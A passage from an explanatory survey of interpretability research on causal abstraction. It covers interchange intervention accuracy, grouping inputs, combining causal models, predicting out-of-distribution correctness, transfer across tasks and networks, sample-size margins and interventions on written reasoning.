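
Most case studies test one network on one collection of inputs, often created for the study. The results may not hold for other inputs for the same task, other tasks, other networks, or ordinary text and photographs.

A finding carries over in a weaker sense if researchers repeat the search on new inputs, tasks or models and find the same variable again. It carries over in a stronger sense if the original alignment still works there without refitting.

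### What an average score can hide

Suppose a causal model fits a network on 80 of 100 inputs. Every swap between two of those 80 has the predicted effect, and every swap involving any of the other 20 fails. Of the 9,900 ordered pairs of different inputs, 80 × 79 = 6,320 succeed, so IIA is about 64 per cent. A network in which a random 64 per cent of swaps succeeded would get the same score, although the causal model would not be reliable for any large group of that network's inputs.

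The early studies of BERT dealt with this by looking for the largest group of inputs within which every swap works, but a single failed swap is enough to keep an input out of such a group. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relaxed the requirement and added a way to sort new inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
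2. Find a candidate alignment for a variable, with DAS or by swapping whole vectors.
3. Try swaps between all pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted answer. Then look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either properties labelled by hand or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

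The first test was on GPT-2 small, trained on a logic puzzle. The answer is "true" if (a and b) or c, where a, b and c each depend on whether two particular symbols match. The starting causal model had only one variable, the final answer. At one location, DAS reached an IIA of about 78 per cent. The inputs there fell into two groups, depending on whether "a and b" is true. IIA was high within each group and low between them.

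We would expect this if the location holds only c. When "a and b" is false, the answer equals c, so replacing c replaces the answer. When "a and b" is true, the answer is always "true", so no swap within that group should change it. Swaps fail only when the two inputs come from different groups and the source's c is false. If a, b and c are each true half the time, such a location would have an IIA of 81 per cent, close to the measured 78.

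Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the causal model as a separate variable, and a second round split it into a and b. They take the result as evidence that the network computes the formula as written rather than the equivalent (a or c) and (b or c). But they knew the formula from the start, which must have made the groups easier to recognise.

Their second test checked the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B finds the answer by its position in the list, using lists of ten people who each fill a container with a drink. Only 24 per cent of pairs had a link. The group that fitted well consisted mainly of questions about the first three items and the last one, which agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found by inspecting each position. Inputs picked out by a classifier that used only the item's position had an IIA of 90 per cent, and those picked out by one that used sparse autoencoder features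 had an IIA of 98 per cent.

The third test shows why a high IIA within a group can be weak evidence for a causal model. The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that holds a city's language and none of its other properties. Overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Within either group, source and base have the same language, so the swap should not change the answer, and even a subspace with no effect on the answer would score highly. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. High IIA within a group supports a causal model only if many of the swaps in that group should change the answer.

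### Several causal models for one network

Inputs that don't fit one causal model may fit another. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. DAS could isolate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, a variable for x + y fitted better than one for y + z or x + z, but none of them fitted every input. The researchers infer that these middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs.

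They therefore assigned the inputs to several causal models. One group of inputs might fit a model in which the layer already holds x + y, and another a model in which it still holds only y. Inputs that fit neither go to a trivial causal model, which specifies only that the network returns x + y + z. This model is always correct because it leaves out the steps that lead to the sum.

This creates a trade-off between coverage and faithfulness. Coverage, which Pîslar and colleagues call strength, is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial causal model. Faithfulness is IIA on those inputs. The method ranks inputs by how well their swaps work and adds them to a group until adding another would lower IIA below a chosen minimum.

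On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single causal model covered more than half of the inputs when the minimum IIA was 100 per cent, but two of the combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. When the minimum was 80 per cent, every causal model covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing and a researcher would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

Some of the gain may come from flexibility, because the method assigns each input to a procedure based on the results of that input's own swaps. It has no rule to explain why different inputs should follow different procedures. The classifier in the fourth step of the later method is a useful check on this, because it has to sort inputs without using their swap results.

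### Predicting right answers on unfamiliar inputs

A search for an alignment may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it. Geiger and colleagues raise this worry in their philosophical paper and expect it to grow as search methods become more powerful. If the variable is a real part of how the network gets its answers, it should help predict which unfamiliar questions the network will get right.

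*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Suppose the model has learned to check prices in dollars and now receives a price in Turkish lira. The researchers take the state that should hold the result of the check from the lira prompt and swap it into many dollar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the causal model predicts, the state probably holds the right result, and the model's answer to the lira question is probably correct too. The resulting score is in effect an IIA for a single source, averaged over many bases. The alignment comes from the familiar prompts, so this is a test of the stronger kind.

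The table compares this score with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise right answers. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.50. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Causal variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price check, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
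| Who receives an object, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about cities, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The causal score was the best predictor in eight of the ten changed settings. Its advantage was smallest on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from abstract algebra to international law. On unchanged MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.79. The causal model for MMLU describes only the multiple-choice format, so it can't detect a mistake about the law.

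All these changes alter the surface of a question but not its structure, as did the earlier tests of Alpaca with irrelevant text and new price ranges. The results are good evidence against the most obvious kind of overfitting, but they provide little evidence about whether the findings hold for questions that need an extra step.

Huang and colleagues also found that alignments with a higher IIA were usually better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but little predictive value, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Two locations with the same IIA can therefore differ in how well they predict the model's correctness on new inputs.

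### From one task to another

Some of the clearest cases of an alignment that works on a new task come from studies of binding. In LLaMA, binding labels estimated from sentences about food worked almost as well on questions about capitals as labels estimated from that task. In the work on characters' beliefs, the researchers' description seemed to hold for more varied stories, but their alignment did not.

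A small change to a task can matter more when it is made to the base than to the source. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, found a subspace in Gemma-2-2B that holds the position of the right choice in multiple-choice questions. They then changed the choice labels but kept the subspace fixed. Every swap worked when both the source and the base used lowercase letters. When the source used digits and the base used the original letters, 92 to 96 per cent of swaps worked. When the base used digits, only 45 to 49 per cent worked, although the model answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly.

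So the model puts the position into this subspace whatever labels the question has, but with digits it must also use something outside the subspace to produce its answer. A researcher who tested digits only in the source would have missed this.

### From one network to another

Repeating a study on more networks has already changed the account of binding. All the language models tested use some mixture of position, name and pointer, though position dominates in one family of designs but not in another.

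In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks follow the same procedure without first working out what the procedure is. They alter parts of each network that play no role in the task, which gives variants that should still follow the original's procedure. Then they measure how well a linear transformation can convert a variant's internal states into those of its own original and into those of the other network. The two networks score 0 if the variant is always closer to its own original, and 1 if it is closer to each of them equally often.

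The researchers checked the score against known answers by writing six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 transformers for each procedure. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two procedures are.

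They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average score between families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which traced the relevant components by hand and found that GPT-2 and Pythia do the task differently. The results also suggest that an explanation of Pythia with 160 million parameters may hold for the version with 2.8 billion, which would save a great deal of work.

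The networks that share a procedure in this comparison also share a family, so their internal states could be alike because of similar training data and design rather than the shared procedure. The comparison also produced unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between the smallest Pythia model and GPT-2 medium. Finally, the method requires researchers to know in advance which components matter for the task.

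Sun and Toneva also used the score to compare two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token of ordinary text. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, and no different from the average for articles and prepositions. These results come from 100 sentences and are preliminary.

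### How many swaps, and which ones

Even on the original task and network, researchers usually test only a sample of the possible swaps. Asiaee treats IIA as an estimate from that sample and works out how far it can be from the true value. If a researcher draws n swaps at random and accepts a risk δ of being wrong, a cautious margin of error is

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), estimating IIA to within five percentage points requires 738 swaps, and estimating it to within one point requires more than 18,000. The study of characters' beliefs used 80 pairs per test, which gives a margin of about 15 points. The margin is smaller for scores near 100 per cent, but even if all 80 swaps succeed, the true IIA could be as low as 95.5 per cent.

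The formula applies only if the researcher chose n in advance. Researchers who check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good will tend to report too high a score. Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version widens the margin for 5,000 swaps from 1.9 to 4.6 points. A better version takes account of how much the results vary. In one test on a compressed network that recognises handwritten digits, it needed 64 swaps to establish a match of at least 90 per cent with the original, while the simple version needed 1,141. Researchers may also deliberately sample more of the swaps that are likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for the extra sampling.

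The results depend on which swaps researchers choose to run, and running more swaps does not settle that choice. The compressed network kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each of those 256 had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time, but when the chance was 50 per cent, they agreed 69 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct measures of agreement under different conditions. The results also depend on how many of the chosen pairs should change the answer. For the small conjunction network, the wrong alignment looked much better over all pairs than over only the pairs where the answer should have changed.

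### What the researcher has to supply

Someone has to propose a causal model before any of these tests can begin. The methods can score a proposed model and show which inputs it fails on, but they can't find a variable that nobody has thought of. Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured search within a task that a person has defined.

The researcher also needs pairs of inputs that differ in the variable being studied and for which rival hypotheses predict different answers. A program can easily generate thousands of such pairs for coloured squares or sums, but they are much harder to create for court judgments or street scenes.

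Finally, most studies keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly. This is sensible because a failed swap then counts against the causal model and can't be blamed on the network's ordinary mistakes. But it means that the findings mostly describe how networks reach correct answers. It also discards a lot of data. If a network answers 85 per cent of questions correctly and must answer both inputs in a pair correctly, about 28 per cent of pairs drop out.

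Muratore and Mathis reduce the first of these demands. They point out that IIA depends only on the answer a causal model predicts after a swap, not on how the model computes it. In their method, the researcher supplies a list of the answers the variable can produce and a rule for which one a swap should give. For multiple-choice questions, the list is the prompt's labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position.

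The network supplies the rest. If it gives the labels of the source probabilities p1 to p4, the share of each label i is

share(i) = p(i) / (p1 + p2 + p3 + p4)

Suppose the second label has a probability of 0.70 and the three others have 0.05 each. The second label's share of the total is 0.70 / 0.85, or 82 per cent. Training then looks for a subspace that, when swapped, moves the share of the base's own second label towards 82 per cent. Nobody has to specify how to find the right answer, or even know what it is.

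On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, this worked about as well as DAS. Carefully matching the training pairs made little difference. In Gemma, giving each base a different partner from the same set changed IIA by 0.07 points when the network's own answers were the target. Keeping the questions that the network got wrong lowered IIA by 0.9 points.

How much the method reduces the researcher's work depends on the variable. To list the possible answers for the carry in an addition, the researcher still has to know how a carry affects the sum. The method did worse than DAS on facts about cities, where the network spreads its probability over many answers. The result also explains less, because it locates the network's choice among the options without testing any account of how the network made that choice. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that several subspaces might pass the test and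 that a swap can work through an unrelated path.

### From artificial to natural material

This approach doesn't need a full procedure, so it suits natural questions, for which nobody can write one. The benchmark includes school science questions from a collection called ARC, and results on these can be compared with those on the artificial questions about coloured objects. The table gives the best IIA for the position of the right choice, for which a random subspace scores 33 per cent.

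| Model and method | Coloured objects | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, DAS | 93% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, new method | 92% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAS | 91% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new method | 91% | 92% |

The scores fall by at most seven points, so the finding that these models use the position of the chosen answer extends to natural questions. This is the weaker kind of generalization, because the researchers ran a new search on each set.

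In a further experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace on all 2,241 science questions in the training set, including the fifth that Gemma got wrong. When they swapped its contents between new questions, the base took on Gemma's answer to the source in 94.8 per cent of 589 pairs. For the 111 pairs in which Gemma had answered the source wrongly, the figure was 85.9 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The swap transfers what the network computed, which can differ from the correct answer.

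The causal model does not cover the science itself. The swaps show how Gemma passes on its choice, and their results would be much the same whether it had reasoned about the question or remembered the answer. Similarly, researchers used mirror images and steering on COCO photographs to study left and right, but they did not test a procedure for understanding the whole scene.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

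The networks in these studies are small by the standards of late 2026. Pîslar and colleagues used only GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Sun and Toneva used models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Muratore and Mathis used models with up to 8 billion. Studies of binding used models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, although they did their detailed work on smaller ones.

Access is a bigger obstacle than size. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish parameter counts, and outsiders can send the models prompts but can't read or replace their internal states. Some studies do include frontier models, for example to test whether models match images by pattern or by object, but they examine only the models' answers. No published case study appears to have tested an explicit causal model by swapping states inside a frontier model, although the developers could run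 such tests.

Long written reasoning is the other large gap. Many current models write thousands of words before they answer, but most case studies examine answers of one or a few tokens. Findings from such short answers do not always carry over. Gemma-4-26B, for example, needed three particular attention heads to match visual patterns when it answered directly, but not when it wrote out its reasoning. Among studies of written reasoning, the search for a carry in models that write out an addition is perhaps the closest to a standard case study, and it found no good alignment.

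Other researchers have begun to intervene on reasoning in different ways. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, the larger with 235 billion parameters, to see whether the answers change. It edits the text rather than the models' internal states. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) builds a causal model whose variables are the steps of the written reasoning. It uses linear equations to estimate from data how much each step depends on earlier ones, rather than proposing a procedure and testing it.

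Some models reason in internal vectors instead of words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each of these hidden steps as a variable and replaces its state. *SCIT* (2026) uses interchange interventions to find which stored part of a step has the effect. It notes that IIA already does this when the researcher has specified the variable beforehand, which is the difficult part in open-ended reasoning.

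Written reasoning also makes swaps harder to set up. Two answers to similar questions rarely have the same length or put the same step in the same place, so there may be no matching location from which to take the replacement state. Extra text also lets a model do more computation, regardless of the text's content. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore argues that a strong test of whether the written steps matter must change them while keeping the amount of step-by-step computation fixed.
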